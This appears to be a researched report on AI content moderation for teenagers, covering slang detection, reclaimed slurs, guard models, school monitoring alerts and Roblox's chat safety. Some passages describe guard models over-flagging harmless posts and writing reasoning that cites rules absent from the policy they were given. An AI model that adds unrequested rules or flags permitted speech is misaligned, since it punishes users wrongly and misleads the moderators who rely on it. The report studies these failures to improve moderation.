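SeTox impressively beat much larger models with only 7 billion parameters. But Gemini 3 Flash, a general model from late 2025, came within five sentences of it without any search. Newer models would probably need even less help with these particular terms, but they would still need help with newer terms, since models learn few words from around their training cutoff.

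Most of SeTox's improvement came from training. Training alone raised the detection rate from 62.1% to 87.6%, and search added another 5.2 percentage points. Search made almost no difference for terms within the original model's knowledge, but added 8.9 points for terms outside it.

The version without search did surprisingly well on terms it apparently never saw in training. The 484 harmful training sentences and 490 harmful test sentences add up to exactly 974, so each term seems to have supplied one sentence to one set or the other. Cui and colleagues think that training on explanations based on search results partly taught the model to infer harmful meanings. The way Qwen3-Max wrote the sentences may also have helped, because it was told to express the harm only through the given term, which can leave an ordinary word where it makes no literal sense. In "I don't want to talk to an Android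 person like you", a reader can guess that "Android" is an insult without knowing why.

A model can therefore label a sentence correctly and still misunderstand it. One test sentence used the Chinese phrase for "deep well ice", which sounds like the Chinese for "mentally ill". The version without search flagged the sentence correctly but explained it as describing someone emotionally cold. A moderator who relied on that explanation would misunderstand the insult.

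### A test that favours searching

The researchers used Google results to decide which terms entered the lexicon, then tested SeTox, which looks terms up on Google. Harmful terms whose meaning couldn't be found on Google were therefore unlikely to be in the test. The researchers also turned search off for the competing models. They left out an obvious comparison with Gemini 3 Flash using search, which might do better than SeTox.

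The false-positive rate is less certain than the detection rate. The published scores imply that SeTox wrongly flagged 2 of the 134 harmless sentences, or 1.5%, and Gemini 3 Flash flagged 4. With so few sentences, SeTox's true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. If 1% of a platform's messages were harmful and SeTox caught 93% of them, 39% of the messages it flagged would be harmful at a false-positive rate of 1.5%, but only 16% at a rate of 5%.

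The harmless sentences also seem to use mainly harmless terms, such as "yyds", which means "the best ever". A harder test would include innocent uses of harmful terms, such as "Android" in a sentence about a phone. The paper gives one example in which SeTox correctly allowed a sentence containing "Android", but no error rate for such cases.

SeTox also has to choose the right words to search for. It selected exactly the intended term in 75% of cases and a longer phrase containing it in another 16%. In one failure, it cut a swear word in half, searched for the wrong fragment and missed the insult.

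### When a meaning counts as public

Cui and colleagues count a term as toxic only if its harmful meaning appears on the first page of search results, a criterion they call public consensus. Without this rule, a single joke definition could lead the classifier to treat an ordinary word as a slur and flag people who had never heard of the joke.

A word can hurt someone long before the public knows its hurtful meaning. For example, pupils in one class might call a boy with a stammer "Wi-Fi" because he "keeps cutting out". A search for "Wi-Fi" returns articles about routers, which may make the model more confident that the message is harmless. The same problem arises on a private gaming server when only its 30 members know what a nickname means. A moderator or pupil would have to supply the definition, and the platform would have to apply it only in that group.

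Public agreement about what a term means also doesn't settle whether it is harmful. The researchers' categories of toxicity include politically sensitive topics, with "river crab", Chinese slang for censorship, as an example. They also say SeTox made an error when it allowed a message about gay films, because distributing them is illegal, although SeTox had identified the term's meaning correctly. A platform elsewhere could use the same search results and reach the opposite decision.

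User-written dictionaries list new slang sooner than edited ones but are less reliable. When Aloraini and Batista-Navarro compiled their dated word senses, they kept a sense from Urban Dictionary only if another source also recorded it. This rule removes invented meanings, but probably also some real ones that are only a few weeks old.

Checking every entry by hand is hard when word lists are long. *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes a system that uses Wiktionary definitions to explain why text was flagged as hate speech. Native speakers helped remove Greek terms that weren't derogatory, but the English and French lists were too long for this. The system also lists all of a term's definitions together, so a model given them still has to work out which sense the message uses.

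A platform used by teenagers might apply a public rule automatically only to meanings that several sources confirm, and send messages that match a definition in a local glossary to a person who knows the group.

### Reclaimed slurs and the missing speaker

For some words, both meanings are already represented in the model, and the difficulty is deciding which one the writer intended. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested this with 300 English posts: 100 containing a slur against Black people, 100 containing a slur against gay men, and 100 containing a slur against women. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post. The majority label was "reclaimed" for about 59% of the posts and "derogatory" for the rest.

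The researchers tested four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Perspective API for comparison. In the basic prompt, they only asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. In a second prompt, they defined both terms and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the community. For ShieldGemma, which checks text against a written policy, they instead added a statement that reclaimed language was allowed. They gave Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard no definitions, because the output format of these two systems didn't vary with the prompt.

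No system agreed well with the annotators. Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, so some did worse than chance. Agreement was lowest for the slur against Black people. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, though it was built for requests to chatbots. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, both when given the definitions.

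The definitions raised four systems' F1 for identifying reclaimed posts by 0.11 to 0.27, but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma's score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, still below the 0.74 it would have scored by always answering "reclaimed".

ShieldGemma's improvement came largely from flagging fewer posts of both kinds, reclaimed and derogatory. On average, the added statement lowered its estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. This was some of the intended effect, but for the slur against Black people the reductions were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13). A platform that made this change would probably miss more real abuse. The general models' explanations changed more than their labels did, and repeated words from the definitions whichever label the models gave.

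Missing information about the author doesn't fully explain these results. The annotators had assumed that the author belonged to the community, and the second prompt gave the models the same information. The models still often disagreed with the annotators, which suggests that the models misread how the word was used in the post. Some disagreement was inevitable, though, because the annotators didn't always agree with one another.

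A platform would face a harder problem, because it usually doesn't know who the author is. If it told the model to assume that every author belonged to the community, the model would excuse outsiders who used the slur as an attack, but without that assumption it would flag friends who used the slur with affection. The conversation and the target's reaction might resolve this, but a better definition can't.

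Chance and Chang expect similar failures with youth slang because definitions in a prompt are fixed while meanings change. That is a fair criticism of a glossary nobody updates, but not of a system that runs a new search for each term. They tested one set of written definitions on fairly old models and acknowledge that retrieval might work differently.

### Guard models that read a written policy

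A written policy can include definitions of slang, and a guard model such as gpt-oss-safeguard can apply them without retraining. The model writes out its reasoning before giving a decision. OpenAI recommends this approach for new or changing harms and for platforms with too few examples to train a classifier. Developers can translate and extend OpenAI's ready-made policies for teenagers, so a platform could add a section on bullying with current terms.

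The model doesn't always apply a policy correctly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model labeled texts under several policies at once. The larger model got every label right for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%. OpenAI also warns that the models' written reasoning can include rules that aren't in the policy. OpenAI's tests in 14 languages measured how well the models answered questions, not how well they classified content.

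*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models applied increasingly difficult policies to 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. The second level added exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrote the policy with invented concepts that the model had to learn from the text. The table shows how often two models identified exactly the right set of broken rules.

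| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This measure is harsh because a model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only 52% of the time. Policies at the third level had about 33 rules, so even equally accurate judgements would have produced a lower score there. But gpt-oss-safeguard's score fell too sharply at the second level for this to explain. Checking one rule at a time prevented most of that drop, but a policy with 29 rules then needs 29 decisions per conversation.

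The third level is the most relevant to slang, because the model has to use meanings it first encounters in its instructions. A one-line definition of "cooked" is much simpler than an invented legal framework, so applying one is probably easier than the results suggest. The errors on the simplest policies are more worrying, because models often matched keywords without checking whether the speaker was quoting or denying a statement. A model given a definition of "cooked" could similarly flag a pupil who was reporting a taunt.

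Long policies can also cause over-flagging. Majumdar and colleagues found that the guard model Shieldstral, when given the full policy, flagged 34% of random Bluesky posts, few of which were harmful. They also tried giving models up to ten past decisions for each kind of harm instead of detailed rules. Gemini 3.5 did almost as well with examples (an F1 of 0.59) as with rules (0.60), but an open model ran about six times more slowly with examples, partly because they included images. They didn't test how decisions change when a platform edits its policy, which matters most for new slang.

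When a policy is stable, a classifier trained on it can do better than models that read it in their prompts. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compared such a classifier with prompted models on the same policy, setting each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe texts.

| System | Computation per item | Tokens written | Harmful requests caught | Harmful replies caught |
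|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, no policy in prompt | 1.0 | 0 | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| Shieldstral | 2.0 | 1 | 40.4% | 65.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 3.0 | 1,758 | 66.1% | 35.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 3.2 | 875 | 62.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, low effort | 13.0 | 554 | 70.6% | 57.2% |

The reasoning models did badly partly because they gave most texts a score near 0 or 1, so a platform can't raise the threshold to reduce false alarms without losing many correct flags. The company Reflection built Iris, trained it on this policy and created the test, so the comparison favours its own model. The test also covers only English conversations with chatbots. Still, the result supports OpenAI's advice to train a dedicated classifier for difficult, well-understood risks.

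### Delay, cost and privacy

Supplying a definition is much faster than retraining. Once someone had found a problem, Sangfor needed about 16 hours for most updates to its guard model. A moderator can add a line to a glossary in minutes, and a search needs no update if someone has explained the term online.

Each message takes longer to check, though. A small trained classifier answers almost immediately, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b wrote an average of 1,758 tokens (words or parts of words) before deciding on each text. At a lower effort setting, it averaged 146 tokens but caught only 41% of harmful requests. SeTox also has to wait for search results, and its paper gives no timings. A platform can deliver the message first and check it afterwards, but then the target may read a taunt before anyone removes it.

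Having a model read a policy for every message is also expensive. Labeling 4,000 posts with the full policy cost Majumdar and colleagues up to $49 with Gemini 3.5 and $63 with GPT-5.6, or 1.2 and 1.6 cents per post. At the lower price, labeling a million posts a day would cost about $12,000 daily. Many of the 4,000 posts had images, so short text messages should be cheaper. In some areas, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select the content that its internal reasoning model reviews, but safety reasoning has still taken up to 16% of all computation in some recent launches.

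Saving definitions would reduce the number of searches. If 20,000 messages a day contained unfamiliar terms but only 500 of those terms were distinct, the platform could search 500 times and reuse the results until the next day. It would still have to pay for a model to read each message. For a word that lasts for years, retraining the model is probably cheaper than giving it the definition millions of times.

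Looking up a term also avoids the need to keep teenagers' messages for training. SeTox sends Google only the term it selects from a message. But it can select too much text, and an unfamiliar "term" may be a classmate's name or a nickname that identifies a victim. A saved glossary avoids sending these searches to another company. A platform with suitable computers can also download gpt-oss-safeguard and run it without sending messages elsewhere. Models such as Gemini 3.5 don't allow this because they are available only through their developers' services.

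## What follows a flag: schools, platforms and chatbots used by teenagers

Suppose a pupil writes "if I fail this test I'm going to kill myself lol" and a classifier wrongly scores it as a real sign of danger. A chatbot might reply with a helpline number, which takes the pupil a few seconds to read. A games platform might replace the message with hash marks. In an American school, the same error could bring a counsellor, a police officer or an involuntary psychiatric examination.

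### School alerts

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation of the results, describes a case from August 2023. Friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican". When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". The school's software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. Her family says that officers strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and 20 days at another school.

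The classifier is only partly to blame. The sentence does describe killing people, and any adult who saw it alone would want to look further. The worst mistake came afterwards, when adults who could have read the earlier messages treated a tasteless joke as a plan. The school also had little choice, since Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the product is meant to find early warning signs before the police need to be involved, and that the school hadn't used it that way.

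The best figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two thirds of them nonissues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. One pupil said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

About one alert in three was therefore useful, which is better than the 14% precision in this report's first worked example. Whether that is good enough depends on how the school responds. When two alerts in three are false alarms, a short talk with a counsellor is acceptable, but a police interview isn't.

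Lurye's cases involved jokes, homework and, in one photography class, pictures that the software wrongly flagged as nudity. None clearly depended on slang or mixed languages. Slang presumably causes more errors, but nobody seems to have counted them.

Schools also have evidence that alerts help. Officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of those may have saved a life, though a lawyer quoted by Lurye says many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic. The figures don't show how many of the hospitalisations were necessary.

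Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that about 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, or 10% of the district, triggered an alert within a year. At the district's arts school, about one in four pupils did. One pupil there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. A counsellor at another school valued even the less serious alerts because they gave her a reason to meet pupils she didn't know.

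That benefit is real, but a school could also get it by having counsellors meet more pupils. To find out whether the software prevents suicides, researchers would have to compare similar schools with and without it. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, found little research on whether these products work. They examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Ten advertised flagging by AI, but only six mentioned a human team that checks the flags. Two offered crisis response by their own staff, who could contact the police at their discretion.

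### How Roblox looks for grooming

On a platform where strangers talk to children, missed harm can be far worse than a false alarm. When US senators Hawley and Durbin (2026) announced an investigation of Roblox in August, they wrote that police had arrested many people over the past decade for serious crimes against children they had met on the platform.

Roblox's safety chief, Matt Kaufman, admitted in remarks reported by TechSpot that the company's older filters covered only a line or a few lines of text. Grooming can take weeks. Roblox (2025) describes a second system, Sentinel, which looks for patterns across a user's messages:

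1. It converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It compares the list with two collections of examples. One comes from users with a long, clean record, and the other from conversations that moderators removed for endangering children.
3. It gives the message a higher risk score if it is closer to the harmful collection, and ignores messages that aren't close to either.
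4. It measures how the user's scores are distributed over time, and sends worrying patterns to human analysts.

A simple average would hide a few alarming messages among hundreds of friendly ones. Sentinel therefore uses skewness, which is high when most scores are low and a few are very high. The standard formula is

skewness = average of (x − μ)³ / σ³

where x is a message's score, μ is the user's average and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose two players both have an average score of 0.10. Half of the first player's messages score 0.05 and half 0.15, which gives a skewness of 0. Of the second player's messages, 95% score 0.06 and 5% score 0.86, which gives about 4.1. Writing ten times as many messages in the same proportions wouldn't change either figure, so the method doesn't penalise players for being chatty. A player whose messages nearly all scored high would have a low skewness,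 but Roblox also flags users whose messages strongly match the harmful examples overall.

The collection of harmless chat is a sensible way to handle slang, because it contains the words Roblox players use. But whether a user has a clean record depends partly on older filters. If those filters wrongly penalized speakers of a dialect, the collection would contain too little of that dialect, and Sentinel would be more likely to misclassify messages written in it.

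Sentinel helped Roblox send about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2025. Users were sending about 6.1 billion messages a day, so there was roughly one report for every 900 million messages. If Roblox acted on single messages, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would produce about 61,000 false alarms a day.

In the same half-year, this early detection accounted for 35% of the child-endangerment cases that Roblox found. The share had risen to nearly 70% for the year to August 2026, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*. Both figures are shares of the cases Roblox found, so they don't show how many it missed.

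### An outside check on Roblox chat

*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) is an independent study of about 2 million messages recorded from public servers of four popular games in 2024 and 2025, after Roblox's filters had acted on them. The researchers divided the messages into blocks of 50 and used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to check for harm that was still visible. People then reviewed samples of the blocks that the model had classified as unsafe with the highest confidence.

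The researchers found bullying, sexual talk, threats and grooming. In one exchange, a player who wanted to meet another drew out details of where the other lived. Roblox masked one line, but the lines around it still revealed the details. The researchers conclude that Roblox filters isolated explicit terms but often misses harm that develops over a conversation. They couldn't see Sentinel's private alerts, and the recordings predate the filter that Roblox introduced in 2026. The study is therefore better evidence about the old filter than about the whole current system.

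The study also gives reason for caution about using a language model to read whole conversations. On 2,000 blocks that people had labelled, gpt-oss-120b missed 29% of the harmful ones, and only 31% of the blocks it flagged were harmful. Even its confident flags were unreliable. People reviewed 440 of them and found that 118 were wrong, including slightly more than half of those for sexual content.

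People can misjudge these chats too. The researchers give "HELP IM DYING" as an example of self-harm or acute distress. That may be correct, but a teenager could easily write it while laughing, or because a character in the game was about to die.

### Languages that a platform's averages hide

Roblox (2025) reports that its classifier for personal information, such as phone numbers and usernames, catches 98% of the relevant conversations in English and has an overall F1 of 94% on real traffic. In its notes on the next version, Roblox reports that the old version scored only 63% on a newer set of tests, while the new one scored 91%. The newer tests may be harder, and language may have changed. The old version also classified messages without the surrounding conversation. Whatever the reason for the gap, a 94% score one year is weak evidence of how a classifier will do on the next year's test.

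The new version of Roblox's voice classifier covers 189 languages, up from 17, but the notes give no separate score for each. Roblox (2026) reports that the classifier catches 61% of violations at a 1% false-positive rate, an average that weights each language by how much people use it. If 70% of speech were in English and the classifier caught 70% of violations there, it could still average 61% while catching only 40% of violations in the other languages.

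Roblox's Kaufman gave a newspaper in Dubai several reasons why chat remained off in most Middle Eastern markets, including the many dialects of Arabic. According to إبراهيم (2026), in *حسابات جديدة للأطفال تربط المحتوى والتواصل بالعمر الحقيقي*, the company will restore chat when its Arabic moderation is as good as its English moderation. In late November, Al Shouk (2026) reported in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* that chat was still off in the United Arab Emirates.

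Switching off chat blocks the harmful messages a classifier would miss, along with every harmless one. This is probably better than pretending that a poor classifier works, but it means Arabic-speaking teenagers lose the feature altogether because training data is scarce.

Rules about who may contact whom work equally well in any language or slang, provided the platform knows its users' ages. *Roblox vows to make changes after Australian regulator found yet more* (Moon, 2026) reports that Australia's online safety regulator found adults could still contact children on Roblox. The company then agreed to block adults from messaging children without a parent's consent and to make children's accounts private by default, according to Monitor's *Alarm za starše* (2026).

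### The EU's reporting duty

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, broken down by the official languages of the member states. This is useful because a company can no longer rely on a single average dominated by English.

A platform could still comply without revealing much about the people this report is about. All varieties of English can share one row, whether the writer speaks standard English, African American English or Singlish. Arabic has no row, although many teenagers in the EU speak it at home. A message that mixes French with Arabic in Latin letters has no obvious place in the table, and if a language identifier labels it French, any errors in handling it are counted in the much larger French total. The law doesn't require figures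 by age either. Much bullying and grooming happens in private messages, which mostly fall outside the law's definition of an online platform.

Accuracy is a weak measure where harm is rare, because a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate if 1% of posts are harmful. A company that counted only the removals it later reversed would miss the harmful posts it never removed. Reports would be much more informative if they gave the miss rate and false-positive rate on a random sample in each language, along with the number of posts that people labelled.

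### Signs of distress in a chatbot

Unlike a school's monitoring software, a chatbot can ask the teenager straight away what they meant. If someone writes "I'm cooked", it can ask whether this is about an exam or something more serious. A false alarm then leads to just one slightly odd question. A miss is worse than on most platforms, because the chatbot may carry on cheerfully or give advice that makes things worse.

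OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. When its systems detect possible self-harm on a teenager's linked account, a small team of trained people reviews the case and can alert a parent. OpenAI acknowledged that some alerts would be false but argued that this was better than staying silent. That November, Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, barred all under-18s from open-ended chats.

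Human review should prevent some false alarms if the reviewers understand the slang, but it can't help with messages that the software never flags. In Yu's tests, the general moderation systems missed most unsafe snippets about self-harm, grooming and mental health. Kabir's team found that models missed more unsafe requests when Bangla was written in Latin letters. Neither team tested ChatGPT's parental alerts, and no published test appears to measure how often those alerts miss a teenager who uses new slang or switches languages. That is a serious gap for a service with users all over the world.

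### The same sentence in seven systems

The classifier a school or company chooses also affects what happens to a message. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million constructed sentences. Most of these combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase, sometimes followed by a call for exclusion or violence. Every group appeared with the same phrases, so differences in how a system rated the groups couldn't come from the wording.

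On the hostile sentences, the average score ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for a moderation service from the French company Mistral. The gap was wider for some groups. For sentences about "woke people", Mistral's service averaged 0.94 and OpenAI's 0.42. The systems agreed more closely about race, gender and sexual orientation than about education, class or personal interests.

The scores somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because 0.6 may not mean the same thing in two systems. OpenAI's service seemed to flag sentences scoring above about 0.40, and Mistral's those above about 0.63. Two systems with different scores can still make the same decision about whether to flag a message, which is what matters to a teenager.

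When a slur appears in a friendly statement, such as "All [slur] are great people", moderation systems' scores can differ by more than their thresholds can explain. For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave these sentences average scores of 0.86 or higher, while OpenAI's service gave them 0.14 or lower. Neither is obviously right, since such a sentence might be affectionate or sarcastic, and neither system had information about the speaker or the conversation. Yet a platform's choice between the two would probably determine whether it blocked or allowed nearly all of these sentences.

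The models are old, and the sentences contain no new slang or mixed languages. Fasching and Lelkes also had no human judgements to compare with the scores. Newer systems might give more similar scores to plain insults, but their scores for slang may well differ more, since each system has learned slang from different text. A school choosing a product should therefore test several on its own pupils' harmless writing before signing a contract.

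### Matching the response to the evidence

A platform has more options than blocking a message or ignoring it. Let p be the probability that a message is really harmful, b the benefit of acting if it is, and c the harm done by acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means when

p > c / (b + c)

The table applies this to a possible taunt, "Nobody would even notice if you unalived yourself". The values of b and c are invented, and people could reasonably choose different ones.

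| Response | Harm if wrong (c) | Benefit if right (b) | Worthwhile when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the recipient help | 1 | 30 | 3% |
| Ask a person to review it | 3 | 40 | 7% |
| Limit its reach until then | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Remove it and warn the sender | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| Notify the sender's parent | 60 | 40 | 60% |

Under these values, an alert with a one in three chance of being right, as in Lawrence, would justify a review and a temporary hold, but not a call to a parent, and certainly not one to the police. A law like Tennessee's sends every apparent threat of mass violence straight to the most severe response.

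The formula uses the probability that a message is harmful, and a classifier's score usually isn't that probability. A platform can estimate it by having people label a random sample of messages from each range of scores and calculating what fraction are harmful. It should do this separately for each language and dialect, because the same score can be weaker evidence of harm in one than in another.

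The right response also depends on the kind of harm. Removing a taunt protects its target, but someone whose plea for help is removed may feel ignored. Alerting a parent can save a teenager's life, or put the teenager in danger if the parent is causing the harm. A reviewer should consider that risk before sending the alert, even when the classifier's confidence score is high.

In Roblox's experiments with milder responses, warnings and short time-outs reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties from abuse reports by 6%. Some of the drop in filtered messages could come from players learning to avoid the filter, but the drop in penalties suggests that some players behaved better. The effects are small, but warnings take little effort to issue.

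Roblox also now rewrites swearing in game chat, so that "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!". This keeps the conversation going, and Roblox tells everyone that the wording has changed. The swearing still counts as a violation, so a player whose slang the filter misreads could get both a rewritten message and a mark on their record. If Roblox extends rewriting beyond swearing, it will need to be careful with words that have several meanings, because a wrong guess would make a teenager appear to say something they didn't mean.

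### Appeals

Even a cautious system will punish some people wrongly, and those people need a way to object. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except the smallest, to tell users why they restricted a post and to give them at least six months to complain. Companies can't use software alone to decide complaints. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, which matters because a missed taunt hurts its target rather than its author.

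Counting successful appeals can understate a platform's error rate, because many people whose posts are wrongly removed may never appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 300 of them wrongly, and 5% of the 300 people who posted them appeal and win. The platform will reverse 15 removals, or 1.5%, when its true error rate on removals is 30%. Teenagers may be especially unlikely to appeal, because the form is tedious or they don't want to explain a joke to an adult. Platforms should have reviewers who know the slang recheck a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody appealed.

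Users also need evidence to appeal. In the Lawrence photography class, the software had deleted the flagged pictures from pupils' accounts. Pupils could prove that the alert was false only because some had copies elsewhere. Schools and platforms should hide disputed material instead of destroying it, at least until the appeal is over. ROOST, an organisation that publishes open safety tools, says the latest version of Sentinel shows reviewers what caused a flag. That should make mistaken flags easier to spot, although the user needs an explanation too.

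### The price of context

Reading more of the conversation can prevent both false alarms and missed grooming, but it also reveals family arguments, crushes and illnesses, including those of friends who never wrote anything alarming.

Schools make this worse when they also monitor pupils at home. Twelve of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and Bloss studied monitor pupils around the clock. Pupils without their own computer do more of their private writing on school computers, so poorer pupils are probably watched most closely.

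Stored conversations can also leak, and making a pupil's private distress public harms someone the system was meant to help. The Independent reported that journalists who requested records from the Vancouver district accidentally received almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted pupil documents. The documents had no password protection, so anyone with the link could have opened them.

A platform can reduce the intrusion without giving up context by having software score messages, keeping the scores for a limited time, and showing people the text only after a worrying pattern appears. A reviewer can start with the few messages around the flag and ask for more only if those aren't enough to reach a decision. Ten earlier messages may be enough to interpret an ambiguous joke, but a trained reviewer may need weeks of messages to assess suspected grooming, and the possible harm is serious enough to justify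 reading them. Reading every pupil's private chats in full, all day, to catch the occasional threat is much harder to defend, particularly while the companies that sell the service publish so little about how often it is wrong.
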